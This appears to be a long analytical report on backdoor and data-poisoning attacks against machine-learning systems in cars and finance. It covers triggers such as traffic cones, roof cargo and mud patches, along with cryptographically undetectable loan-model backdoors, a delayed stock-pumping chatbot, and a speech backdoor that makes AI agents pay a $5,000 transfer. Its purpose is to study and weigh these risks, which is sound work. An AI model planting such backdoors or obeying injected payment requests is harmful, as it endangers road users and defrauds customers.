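*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one on its side, placed close together near the edge of the neighbouring lane. The researchers found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, so ordinary roadworks should rarely activate the backdoor. They added the cones to images from TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 training images of roads, and changed the labels so that the lane lines bent the wrong way. They then trained four kinds of lane detector on the altered data.

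The error is the angle, in the picture, between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one. With 20 poisoned images (0.6% of the training set), the average error on pictures with the cones was between 16° and 25°, depending on the model. With 100 poisoned images, it was between 21° and about 25°. Clean models were wrong by about 3° at most on the same pictures. On pictures without the cones, the backdoored models were as accurate as the clean ones.

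Anyone who checked the labels would notice lane lines that bend the wrong way, so the team also made a version with labels that look correct. Lane detectors shrink each picture before processing it. The researchers changed pixels in a photograph of a right-hand bend so that it still looked normal at full size but became a photograph of a left-hand bend with the two cones when shrunk. A person checking the label "right-hand bend" would therefore see a picture that matched it, while the model learned to apply that label to a left-hand bend with cones. The attacker has to guess which shrinking method the developer uses, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that the team examined used one of two common methods.

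The team then put backdoored models on a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, and tested them in a car park and on an ordinary road. Near the cones, the smaller vehicle's model mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, so the vehicle turned left and hit the trees beside the road. Han, Yang and colleagues provide pictures and videos of these drives but no success rate, so it is unclear how typical the crash was.

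The cones would probably often fail on a moving car, because their position in the picture changes constantly as the car approaches. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, repeated the cone attack on altered pictures. They scored an attack by the share of lane points that the model placed within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. For one model, the score fell from 94% to 55% when the cones were in a different part of the picture, and to 51% in simulated sunlight. Even these low scores probably overstate the attack's success. Another trigger, a white square, scored 53% on a different model under every condition, including the one it was designed for, which suggests that about half the points count as successes even when a trigger does nothing.

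Their own attack, BadLANE, replaced the cones with shapeless patches of brown pixels that resemble mud on the road or on the camera lens. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the score for the same model stayed at 87% when the patch moved and 92% in sunlight. The researchers also tested the attack on a small robot that drove at 1 km/h along a straight indoor track. The robot left its lane in 4 of 60 runs with a clean track and lens, 55 of 60 with a mud-patterned sticker the size of a sheet of paper on the track, and 49 of 60 with a dirty lens. They used the backdoored model in all 180 runs, so part of the effect could be that the sticker and dirt would confuse any lane detector.

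Mud is also a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The backdoor responded about as well to photographs of real mud that the model had never seen in training as it did to the artificial patches. A car with this backdoor might therefore leave its lane when it encountered ordinary mud on the road, and the carmaker would start investigating before the attacker had done anything.

The mud patches look artificial in the training pictures, so a developer who checks the pictures may notice them. For their attack, DBALD, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to paint a small cone or a splash of mud into each picture, at the spot on the road that most influenced the model. A detector of manipulated images flagged 59% of BadLANE's poisoned pictures of city streets but under 3% of DBALD's. DBALD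 requires more knowledge than the earlier cone attack, because the attacker must have the training data and know which model the victim will use.

These attacks were less successful in harder tests. DBALD's average success rate was between 81% and 95% on TuSimple, which shows motorways, and between 67% and 77% on a dataset of busy city streets. Against one lane detector, BadLANE's success rate fell from 90% on TuSimple to 55% on the city dataset. Liao and colleagues then photographed real cones on four closed roads by day and night. DBALD's success rate on these 100 photographs was 57%, and simulated rain reduced it to 45%. This rate again appears to count lane points rather than photographs, and no car was steering, so 57% doesn't mean that 57 cars in 100 would leave their lane.

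### Hiding the car in front

A second sensor might catch a camera's mistake, but LiDAR models can have backdoors too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, taught a model to overlook any car with a certain object on its roof. They added the object to some of the cars in the training scans and deleted the labels for those cars. An attacker's aim would be to make a self-driving car rear-end another, and the researchers suggest insurance fraud as a motive.

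For the real-world test, the researchers fitted a LiDAR to a car and drove it towards a parked Honda, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. With a 1.1-metre cargo bag on the Honda's roof, the backdoored model missed the Honda in 96% of 187 scans. The miss rate was 95% when the Honda was moving and 92% when the bag was 10 centimetres out of place. Without the bag, the model still detected the Honda reliably. This is some of the best physical evidence for any vehicle backdoor, although the researchers only scored the model's detections and didn't connect it to a braking system.

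In these tests, 14% of the training scans contained the trigger, which is a large share. In computer tests with 2%, the success rate was still above 50%. The larger problem for an attacker is that objects not used in training also triggered the backdoor. The model missed the Honda in 76% of scans with a suitcase on the roof and in 76% with a cardboard box. Drivers often carry luggage on the roof in summer, so this backdoor would probably also be discovered early.

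### Other drivers as the trigger

An attacker can trigger a backdoor by driving near the victim, without leaving anything on the road. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work on trajectory prediction, in which an attacker's car followed a particular path to make the victim's model mispredict where that car would go. A wrong forecast may not cause a wrong manoeuvre, because a cautious planning program may still keep its distance. The paper's own attack therefore targets an end-to-end driving agent, so that the trigger leads directly to a steering or braking command.

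The agent learned from drives recorded in the MetaDrive simulator. In 10% of the poisoned data, two cars overtook the agent at the same time, one on each side, and the recorded response was a sudden left turn. On the easiest roads, the trained agent reached its destination in all 100 test drives without the trigger and in none with it. On the hardest roads, it failed in 33% of drives without the trigger, compared with 18% for a clean agent, so a careful buyer might have noticed something wrong. A more complicated trigger, in which one car braked while the other overtook, worked in only 56% of drives on these roads.

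At first the agent also swerved when a single car overtook it, which happens constantly in real traffic. Chen and colleagues reduced these false alarms from 100% to between 0% and 11% by adding an equal number of examples in which similar traffic led to normal driving. However, this requires the attacker to control even more of the training data.

The experiment is less realistic than the tests with cones or cargo bags for two reasons. First, the simulator gave the agent a tidy summary of its surroundings instead of raw camera or LiDAR data. Second, the researchers assume the attacker works for an outside labelling company, but the attack changes the recorded steering and the rewards that the agent learns from, which a company hired to draw boxes around pedestrians couldn't normally edit.

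Burbano and colleagues went to the other end of the chain and planted a backdoor in the control program. This is usually a short formula and not a neural network. One common type, used for cruise control, computes the acceleration command $u_k$ as

$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i T_s + K_d\,\frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

Here $e_k$ is the difference between the actual and desired distance to the car ahead, and $T_s$ is the time between measurements. Engineers can tune the constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ on recorded driving data. The attacker changes this data slightly so that the tuned car behaves normally except when it meets one rhythm, to which it overreacts, much as a playground swing goes higher and higher when pushed at the right intervals.

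In the main scenario, three cars drive in a line. The attacker leads, speeding up and slowing down about every 11 seconds, and the middle car's clean cruise control copies the rhythm. The victim's car, at the rear, has a backdoored controller that overreacts until the car hits the middle one. The attacker's car is undamaged. In a realistic driving simulator, the victim crashed in every test in which the attacker accelerated and braked hard (3.5 to 5 metres per second squared). With gentler driving, it crashed in 33% or 78% of tests, depending on the type of controller. Cars with clean controllers never crashed. Small laboratory robots moving at 1 metre per second crashed in half the runs with the mildest manoeuvre and in all the runs with harsher ones.

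The team used an automated testing tool to search for dangerous manoeuvres, and it found one crash in 60 runs. At each moment the tool selected whatever brought the cars closer, but this attack has to let the gap grow first. Like the laboratory checks on Volkswagen's diesels, the search never tried the right conditions. But a formula with so few constants is much easier to inspect than a neural network, and an engineer who suspected this problem could calculate the car's response to every rhythm in advance. The simulated victims also had no system for detecting strange behaviour and taking evasive action.

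Vision-language models, which process images and text together, are a newer target because some developers use them to interpret traffic scenes. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a backdoor that uses graffiti and cross-lingual text as triggers. The poisoned model did better than the original on most measures of ordinary performance, so a buyer comparing scores might have preferred it. The harm such a backdoor could do depends on whether the model only describes the scene or also chooses the manoeuvre.

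The table lists the experiments roughly from most to least realistic.

| Trigger | Part of the system | Most realistic test | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traffic cones | Lane detection | Two vehicles in a car park and on a road | One vehicle hit trees; no success rate given |
| Cargo bag on a roof | LiDAR detection | Scans from a real moving car, with no braking | Car ahead missed in 96% of scans |
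| Mud or a dirty lens | Lane detection | Small indoor robot at 1 km/h | Left its lane in 104 of 120 runs |
| Rhythmic speed changes by another car | Cruise control | Laboratory robots at 1 metre per second | Crashes in 50% to 100% of runs |
| Painted-in cone or mud | Lane detection | 100 photographs on closed roads | Score of 57% |
| Two cars overtaking at once | End-to-end driving agent | Simulator with simplified input | Failure in every drive |

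### From a wrong lane to the trees

The vehicles in these experiments had few of the safeguards that cars sold to the public may have. The indoor robot followed a simple program that kept it between whatever lane lines the model output. To see what a real attack would have to overcome, suppose a driver-assisted car approaches a right-hand bend where somebody has placed the two cones, and its lane detector indicates a left-hand bend.

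The first obstacle is that driving software usually combines many pictures over time, so a single bad one doesn't turn the wheel and the cones would have to fool the model repeatedly. If they worked over 10 metres of road, a car at 40 km/h would cover that stretch in 0.9 seconds, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second would record 27. This tracking removes scattered errors well, but it gives little protection if nearly all 27 pictures produce the same wrong lane. The cone trigger's sensitivity to position and light suggests that its errors would be scattered. The errors caused by mud or the cargo bag looked much steadier.

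Data from other sensors could then conflict with the camera's. LiDAR or radar should detect the trees and any oncoming cars, though neither necessarily shows which way the painted line goes. Some cars have no such check on their steering. *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) examined a Tesla whose lane detection relied on cameras, and recommended comparing the lane detection results with radar and GPS. An attacker could try to plant a backdoor in each sensor's model, but would then need a trigger that worked on all of them at once.

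A detailed map would show that the road bends to the right. Robotaxis often depend on such maps, but a cheaper lane-keeping system may not have one. The map is also least useful near traffic cones, which often mean that workers have moved the lanes. Software that gives the camera more weight than the map at roadworks would drop this safeguard where the attacker needs it to.

Emergency braking may not help much in this case. Carmakers design it mainly for vehicles and pedestrians in front of the car, so it could well react to an oncoming lorry but not to a ditch or an empty lane. Even if it brakes late, it might make the crash less severe. None of the lane experiments described above included it.

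That leaves the driver, who has very little time. Burbano and colleagues use a lane 3.6 metres wide and a car 2.09 metres wide, in which case the car touches the line after moving about 0.76 metres sideways. If the system steers so that the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate $a$, the time to move a distance $y$ is

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2y}{a}}$$

The car reaches the line after 1.2 seconds with gentle steering ($a$ = 1 metre per second squared) and after 0.7 seconds with hard steering ($a$ = 3). Jing and colleagues cite reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events, so a driver could just about keep the gently steered car in its lane, but the sharply steered car would be more than 2 metres off course before the driver responded. Limiting how sharply the system can steer is therefore a safeguard, and probably a more dependable one than the driver's attention.

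These five safeguards aren't independent, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. Tracking uses the same lane detector that has the backdoor, and a driver who has come to trust the system may be looking elsewhere. All five could therefore fail together more often than once in 100,000 attempts, the rate if each failed independently one time in ten. On a road without a detailed map, a car that steers by camera alone has only tracking, emergency braking and the driver left.

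### What happened in a Tesla

Jing and colleagues tested whether a false lane could get past a production car's safeguards. They used a Tesla Model S running 2018 software and worked out how to read the lane detector's input and output from the car's computer. They then used a program to search for the least noticeable road markings that would make the detector report a false lane. A single white strip, 1 centimetre wide and 1.5 metres long, was enough to do this.

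At a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop, they put down such markings and switched on automatic steering. The car, travelling at about 40 km/h, followed the false lane for 5.1 metres to the left, into the oncoming lane, and kept going. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and replied that drivers must pay full attention. It mentioned no plan to fix the problem.

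The researchers calculate that the swerve took 0.92 seconds, too little time for a driver to react. That figure matches a car already travelling at 30° to its lane when the swerve begins. A real car needs time to turn that far, so the driver probably had somewhat longer, though perhaps not long enough to stay out of the other lane.

The Tesla's model had no backdoor, and the markings were an adversarial example. The result is still relevant to backdoors because the rest of the car responds to a false lane in the same way, whatever caused the lane detector to report it. Nothing later in the chain stopped the error in that car at that crossroads. However, the location favoured the attack because it had no real lines to contradict the false one, and the software dated from 2018. Some current cars may cross-check lanes much more thoroughly.

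The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone could get a backdoor into a production car, though some routes clearly exist. Chen and colleagues point out that well-known driving datasets credit outside companies or online workers for their labels. Han, Yang and colleagues attacked types of lane detector that also appear in Baidu's Apollo system and in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. A research attack is probably easiest to turn into a real one against an open project like OpenPilot, because an attacker can study its models and code in advance.

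The amount of poisoned data used in several of these attacks would be a serious obstacle to attacking a large carmaker. They poisoned 10% or more of the training data, which would mean a million pictures in a collection of ten million, far more than one dishonest labeller could slip in. The 20 images used in the cone experiment would be much more practical, but that training set had only 3,626 images, and the researchers didn't test whether 20 would still be enough in a collection a thousand times larger.

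Later training on clean data would also weaken the backdoor, though perhaps not by much. After 50 rounds of this training, DBALD's score fell from 74% to 64%, and BadLANE's fell by 7 points. Carmakers regularly replace their machine-learning models, but a new model trained on the same poisoned archive could acquire the backdoor again.

### Crashes, targeted attacks and stopped fleets

Sudden braking is probably the easiest harm to cause. Most safeguards in a car are designed to slow it down when something seems wrong, so they are unlikely to block a false command to brake. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a backdoor that made the agent brake ended between 53% and 100% of drives early, depending on the trigger and the road. A simple defence, smoothing the recorded movements before training, cut failures for the most effective trigger to between 21% and 31%, but did nothing against a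 backdoor that made the agent turn left. On a real road, the damage from sudden braking would depend on how close the car behind was. Drivers already know false braking as an ordinary fault, so a few cases might not arouse suspicion.

A backdoor could plausibly cause a local crash by making a driver-assisted car that steers by camera follow a false lane. A backdoored model has steered a small vehicle into trees and, separately, a production car has followed a false lane into oncoming traffic. However, no experiment has yet tested a backdoored model in a production car with all its safeguards operating. The attack is less plausible against a robotaxi with LiDAR and detailed maps, although a robotaxi has no driver to correct any remaining mistakes.

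An attack on one chosen passenger is much less plausible. A driving model usually receives no information about who is in the car, so the trigger would have to be on the road or in nearby traffic. Cones used as a trigger would affect every passing car with the same backdoor. A trigger that involves another vehicle, such as the cargo bag or the rhythmic driving, would let the attacker follow the victim and choose the moment. Even then, the attacker would need to know that the model in the victim's car had the backdoor, and couldn't control how serious the crash would be.

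None of these experiments tested a fleet-wide stop. An update could deliver the same backdoor to every car overnight, but the cars would stop together only if they all encountered the trigger at the same time. A change in the weather or a date could do that, unlike cones or cargo bags. A model that receives only camera images has no access to the date, so an attacker with enough access to use one would find it simpler to write the condition into ordinary software, as somebody allegedly did in Newag's trains. Snow is a more natural trigger for a vision model. If it made every car in a city pull over at once, few passengers would be hurt directly, but the cars could block ambulances and fire engines. Robotaxis have already stalled in large numbers by accident.

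## What could a backdoor do in a financial system?

A backdoor in a financial model can put money straight into the attacker's account, which is rarely true of one in a hospital or a car. But banks expect theft, and they can stop or reverse many payments. A rough way to estimate the damage is

$$\text{loss} \approx v \times n - r$$

where $v$ is the value of each decision that the backdoor corrupts, $n$ is the number of these decisions before somebody notices, and $r$ is the money the firm recovers. Payment caps, trading limits and customer complaints all reduce $v$ or $n$, and they do so even if nobody suspects a backdoor.

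### Fraud and money-laundering detection

Banks use models to estimate how likely each payment is to be fraudulent and to look for patterns that suggest money laundering. A thief or launderer would gain from a model that let certain payments through. An attacker could supply the trigger by making a payment to an unusual kind of shop, for an odd amount or with a particular phrase in the payment reference.

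Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, tested a backdoor of this sort on three public datasets of bank customers' transactions, which ranged in size from 3,890 to 721,580 transaction histories. The researchers kept only each transaction's merchant category code, a number that identifies the type of business. In the basic attack, they added a rare code to the end of 10% of the training histories and reversed those histories' labels. A customer could then activate the backdoor by buying something from a business with that code.

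The best-hidden version started from a clean model and changed only the numbers that represent two rare codes. For a customer who has never used businesses with those codes, the backdoored model gives exactly the same answer as the clean one, and accuracy on ordinary histories didn't change. With the trigger added, four types of model gave the attacker's answer for 82% to 86% of customers in the largest dataset but only 41% to 67% in the smallest. The 41% result is almost useless to an attacker, because that model was already wrong about 38% of customers without the trigger.

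A more effective version had extra parts that detected a pair of rare codes and then switched to a second set of answers, which matched the attacker's choice at least 95% of the time. But a bank would see the extra parts if it compared the network's structure with the one it had ordered.

These models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups the customer belonged to, or whether the customer was married. None was trained to detect fraud. Even the models trained on clean data were right only 55% to 64% of the time, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Fraud is also rare, which would make the same poisoning method hard to use against a fraud detector. If 1% of a bank's 500,000 recorded transfers are fraudulent, it has 5,000 examples of fraud, but an attacker would need 50,000 disguised frauds to poison 10% of the records. Poisoning a smaller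 share might be enough, but we can't tell from an experiment on marital status.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues studied poisoning without a trigger in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, but they used much more realistic data, about a million real transfers that customers of an Italian bank made between 2012 and 2015. Nearly all were legitimate, so the researchers generated artificial frauds until these made up about 1% of the total. In their simulation, thieves have already taken over some customers' accounts. They study each victim's spending, train their own imitation of the bank's fraud detector, and lower the amount of each planned transfer until the imitation accepts it. If the bank's detector also accepts the transfer, the transfer is added to the training data as a legitimate payment. The bank retrains its detector every week or two, and the thieves gradually take larger sums.

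In the simulation, thieves who knew everything about the detector went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros from 30 victims. When the thieves had partial or no knowledge, which is more realistic, the bank detected between 55% and 91% of the attacks. They still took an average of €41,995 to €388,342, depending on the setup, in some cases over a couple of months. These sums are probably too high, because the simulated victims were protected only when the detector flagged a transfer. A real customer who lost thousands of euros would be likely to phone the bank.

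As a defence, the researchers also trained the detector on artificial frauds that imitate a careful thief. Against thieves with limited knowledge, this reduced the stolen amount by at least 32% and sometimes stopped the theft completely. However, it increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, and most of the transfers these detectors flagged were legitimate even without the defence.

The most relevant finding for backdoors is that the bank itself mislabeled the poisoned records, so the thieves needed no accomplice. A launderer might be able to exploit this with less risk, by making ordinary payments that share an unusual feature until the model treats the feature as a sign of safety. Nobody loses money in these payments, so nobody complains, and $n$ could become large. But once investigators understood one suspicious payment, they could use the shared feature to search the bank's records for all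 the others. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of attack.

Banks sometimes train a model together without exchanging customers' records, a method called federated learning. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how a dishonest participant could use it to plant a backdoor in fraud screening or credit approval in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of 17 types of attack on financial AI. They also warn that results are hard to reproduce because firms keep their datasets private, and that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks. The attack research has similar gaps. Ermilova and colleagues used data from real customers but did not test fraud detection. Paladini and colleagues did test it, though most of the frauds in their data were invented.

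### Credit decisions

The best-known example of a financial backdoor is a thought experiment in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or refuses loans based on each customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The model passes the bank's accuracy check, but Snoogle has hidden a mechanism in it that turns any refusal into an approval if somebody changes the application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle then secretly sells loan applicants the changes that will get them approved.

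Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in a precise sense. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ the backdoored one, each of which answers 1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The attacker has a secret key that turns any application $x$ into a very similar one, $x'$, for which

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model $\tilde h$ from the clean model $h$ without the key. How much can be proved depends on what the bank can examine.

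If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the proof covers every kind of classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, the technique used to show that a software update comes from its maker. The check treats most of the application as a message and some of its least important digits as a signature. When the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could test applications for years without finding one that activates the backdoor. A customer who buys one altered application can't use it to make another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption most modern cryptography also depends on.

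If the bank can also read the weights and the training data, the proof covers only some simple networks, such as

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$ from data. A malicious trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to $x$ then shifts each angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and so reverses the decision. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) cannot be solved efficiently. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on related problems.

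Either method would be hard to use on a real loan model. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, but the last four digits of a loan amount hold only about 13 bits, and the form in the example has few other places to hide a signature. A secret four-digit code would fit, but about one honest applicant in 10,000 would enter it by chance. A model that processed scanned documents or years of transactions would have much more room.

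Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is also easy to find in the weights. That doesn't help a bank that uses the model over the internet without seeing the weights. The lattice version is hard to find even in the weights, but it has only one hidden layer, whose random numbers never change during training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a further weakness in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which is that somebody without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's own.

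Later work has moved closer to practice. Eggen and colleagues put a related backdoor into two modern types of image classifier, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks that meet strict design conditions. Their backdoor has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. None of these three studies planted a backdoor in a bank's loan model.

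Retraining might not remove a backdoor from a bank's model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged. But the bank would presumably investigate if its model stayed exactly the same through repeated retraining.

Even if nobody could find the backdoor in the model, the bad loans would still appear in the bank's accounts. If the bank caps these loans at \$20,000 and Snoogle sells 100 approvals, the bank can lose at most \$2 million. Separate checks of identity and income would stop some of the applicants, and any customer Snoogle recruits could report it. The scheme would do the most damage at a lender that approves loans automatically within seconds, because defaults may not appear for months.

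A lender could also want a backdoor in its own model, so that the model refuses loans to a certain group but treats them fairly when a regulator tests it, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to lower their emissions during tests. The victims would be unlikely to notice, because people who are refused a loan rarely learn how the model would have treated someone else.

### Trading and forecasting

A trader who knew when a fund's model was about to falsely forecast a rise in a share's price could buy the share first and then sell it to the fund at a higher price. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first backdoor for models that forecast several related series of numbers. Such a model learns by predicting what came next in past data, so the researchers inserted a short trigger pattern into the data, followed by the false pattern they wanted the model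 to predict. The model learned to predict the false pattern whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers mention stock prediction as a possible target but illustrate the attack with road traffic.

The early attacks could control at most 12 time steps of a forecast. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 720. Poisoning 1% of the training examples was enough, and the average error on clean data changed by less than 1%. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) adds a way to choose when the false pattern appears within the forecast. On a weather dataset, the backdoored model's forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by an average of 3.48 on the paper's error measure, compared with 23.22 for the method of Lin and colleagues.

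The attacker in *BadTime* needs a lot of access. They must run the platform on which the victim trains the model and later alter some of the model's live input data. Further training on half of the original data removed the backdoor almost completely.

These experiments measure how closely a forecast follows the attacker's pattern, not whether the attacker would profit. Tampering with a traffic sensor may go unnoticed, but many firms receive the same share prices and could see that one feed was different. A dishonest trader could instead create the trigger with real orders, but these cost money, and other people's orders would distort the pattern.

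The profit from a successful attack might also be small. A common rule of thumb for how far an order moves a price is

$$\text{price change} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the share's typical daily movement, $Q$ is the size of the order and $V$ is the day's total trading. If a share usually moves 2% a day and the backdoor makes a fund buy 1% of the day's volume, the price rises by about 0.2%. An attacker who holds \$5 million of the share gains about \$10,000 before costs. To move the price ten times as far, the fund would have to place an order a hundred times as large, equal to the whole day's trading. A limit on the size of the fund's orders therefore restricts the attacker's profit too. Shares that trade thinly are better targets, although it's harder to buy or sell many of them without attracting attention.

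The fund can lose far more than the attacker gains if the false forecasts affect its whole portfolio for a long time, as the client losses at Two Sigma suggest.

A chatbot that gives financial advice could raise a stock's price by persuading many customers to buy it. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that gives sensible answers about a certain stock until people have asked about it a set number of times, such as 10,000, and then predicts a 500% rise within 24 hours. The attackers, who bought the stock earlier, sell to the chatbot's customers. They don't have to do anything to activate the backdoor on the day, but an ordinary language model doesn't count questions across conversations, so they would have to add a counter to the software around it. A forecast of 500% would also attract complaints almost immediately. A backdoor that slightly favored one company's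 funds would last longer and might earn more.

### AI agents that can move money

The most direct experimental evidence of a backdoor leading to a payment comes from Krčo and colleagues at Imperial College London. They first trained speech models to tell 251 speakers apart, using audiobook recordings. They then trained each model to perform a hidden behaviour when it heard Judi Dench's voice and to transcribe other people normally. In the payment test, the model was trained to add a request for a \$5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of whatever Dench said.

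They tested this on 190 genuine clips of Dench from recording sessions not used in training, and on 80 clips of other people. Whisper added the request to its transcripts of 93.2% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of the others. For a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes speech directly, the figures were 77.4% and 3.3%. The researchers then gave a sample of the altered transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, as if each were a message from the user.

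| Speech model | Request added to Dench's clips | Claude Haiku paid | GPT-4o paid | Claude Sonnet paid | Claude Opus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | 47.9% | 57.3% | 70.8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 48.9% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 76.0% |

The payment rates count only transcripts that contained the request, so multiplying them by the share of transcripts that did gives a rough estimate of how often a clip of Dench's speech would lead to a payment. The estimate ranges from 38% with Qwen and Haiku to 77% with Whisper and Opus. These figures are averages, and results varied a lot between training runs. For GPT-4o with Whisper's transcripts, the standard deviation over three runs was 40.7 percentage points.

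The agents had little reason to refuse the request because it was part of the user's own message. Developers can train an agent to distrust instructions in web pages and emails, but its job is to do what the user asks. A more obedient agent might pay even more often. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* therefore recommends confirming payments through another channel.

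Dench was an easier target than the four other actors the researchers tried. In the simpler fixed-phrase test with Whisper, the success rate was 90.2% for Dench, 67.7% for Michael Sheen, 61.5% for Ryan Gosling, 53.2% for Naomi Watts and 49.9% for Dev Patel. The researchers ran the payment test only with Dench, so its results probably overstate the danger to most people. Voices that resemble the target's can also activate the backdoor by mistake. With Watts as the target, Whisper produced the phrase for 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers who sounded most like her.

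Sound quality also affects the attack, which is especially relevant to telephone banking. Background noise reduced Dench's rate only to 81.4% and echo to 83.5%, but limiting the sound to the frequency range of a telephone line reduced it to 53.2%. The results varied so much between training runs that the attack might work almost every time on one copy of the model and hardly at all on another.

Ordinary retraining on unrelated speech nearly removed the backdoor from Whisper. In separate runs, it cut the success rate from 55.4% to 2.3% for Patel and from 66.4% to zero for Watts. It was less effective on Qwen, where the rate fell from 41.8% to 19.2% for Patel and only from 50.9% to 45.7% for Watts. Training that included the target's own voice with correct transcripts removed the backdoor from Qwen as well, but a bank wouldn't know whose voice to include.

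The researchers also trained Whisper to add or remove a "not" in what Dench said. An investor's "don't sell" could then reach an agent as an order to sell. The attack worked in 35% of the clips where such a change was possible, but it also damaged the model's ordinary performance. On one benchmark, the share of wrongly transcribed words rose from 6.7% to 19.7%.

Whoever controls the receiving account gains from a false transfer. A cap on payments would limit $v$, and requiring a person to approve every new recipient would block most attempts. Anyone who reads the transcripts would notice a request for \$5,000 in nine out of ten of them. Krčo and colleagues point out that one transfer may be enough, so a criminal would do better with a backdoor that rarely activated. A bigger theft would require wider permissions, such as those the Binance thieves obtained with stolen credentials.

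### Could a shared model harm the whole market?

Zeng and colleagues argue that small changes to a financial model can cause lasting harm across the system, because the model's outputs trigger other automated steps and later become training data. This is plausible, but a backdoor would need very favourable conditions to disrupt a whole market. A model shared by many firms would have to determine a large part of all trading or lending. The backdoor's trigger would have to reach most of those firms at about the same time and push them in the same direction, and other firms would have to be unable or unwilling to take the other side.

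Suppose 20 funds use the same trading model and the trigger makes each sell 1% of a day's volume in the same share. Together they sell 20%, and the rule of thumb above gives a fall of $2\% \times \sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.9%, which is less than half the share's usual daily movement. But the rule describes normal markets. In a panic, other traders stop buying, and the same orders could push the price down much further.

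Firms that share a language model won't necessarily make the same trades, because one bank may use it to summarise reports and another to write software or answer customers. A shared model that directly sets prices, credit limits or trading positions would be more dangerous, even if far fewer firms used it.

Official warnings have concentrated on shared weaknesses that can cause harm without an attacker. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common flaws in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and make a market shock worse. In an October 2025 report on monitoring the financial sector's use of AI, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, drew attention to firms' dependence on a small number of AI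 suppliers and to gaps in the data that authorities collect. A backdoor in a widely used model would be a deliberate version of such a weakness. But the warnings aren't evidence that anyone has planted one, or that today's shared models control enough trading for a backdoor to cause a crash.

A shared fraud detector seems more likely than a trading model to cause widespread disruption. If many banks bought the same detector and a backdoor triggered by a certain date made it reject legitimate payments, people could be unable to buy food or fuel even though no money had disappeared. The banks could probably switch to simpler rules within hours or days and accept more fraud in the meantime. The attacker would earn nothing directly, so a saboteur or an extortionist would have more reason than a thief to attempt it.

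## Who would use a backdoor when easier attacks exist?

A criminal who wants money from a hospital, a carmaker or a bank can usually get it without attacking a machine-learning model. In February 2024 a gang broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the gang had logged in with stolen credentials and nine days later released ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million.

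Attackers can also bribe insiders. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid overseas support staff to copy customer records, then used the records to trick customers into handing over money. Coinbase expected this to cost it between $180 million and $400 million. The same year, an intrusion into Jaguar Land Rover's ordinary computer systems stopped its factories for more than a month.

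Even someone who wants to misuse an AI system has a quicker option in prompt injection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that instructions hidden in an email, a website or a code repository can make an AI agent leak data or run malicious code. An attacker whose first email fails can reword it and try again.

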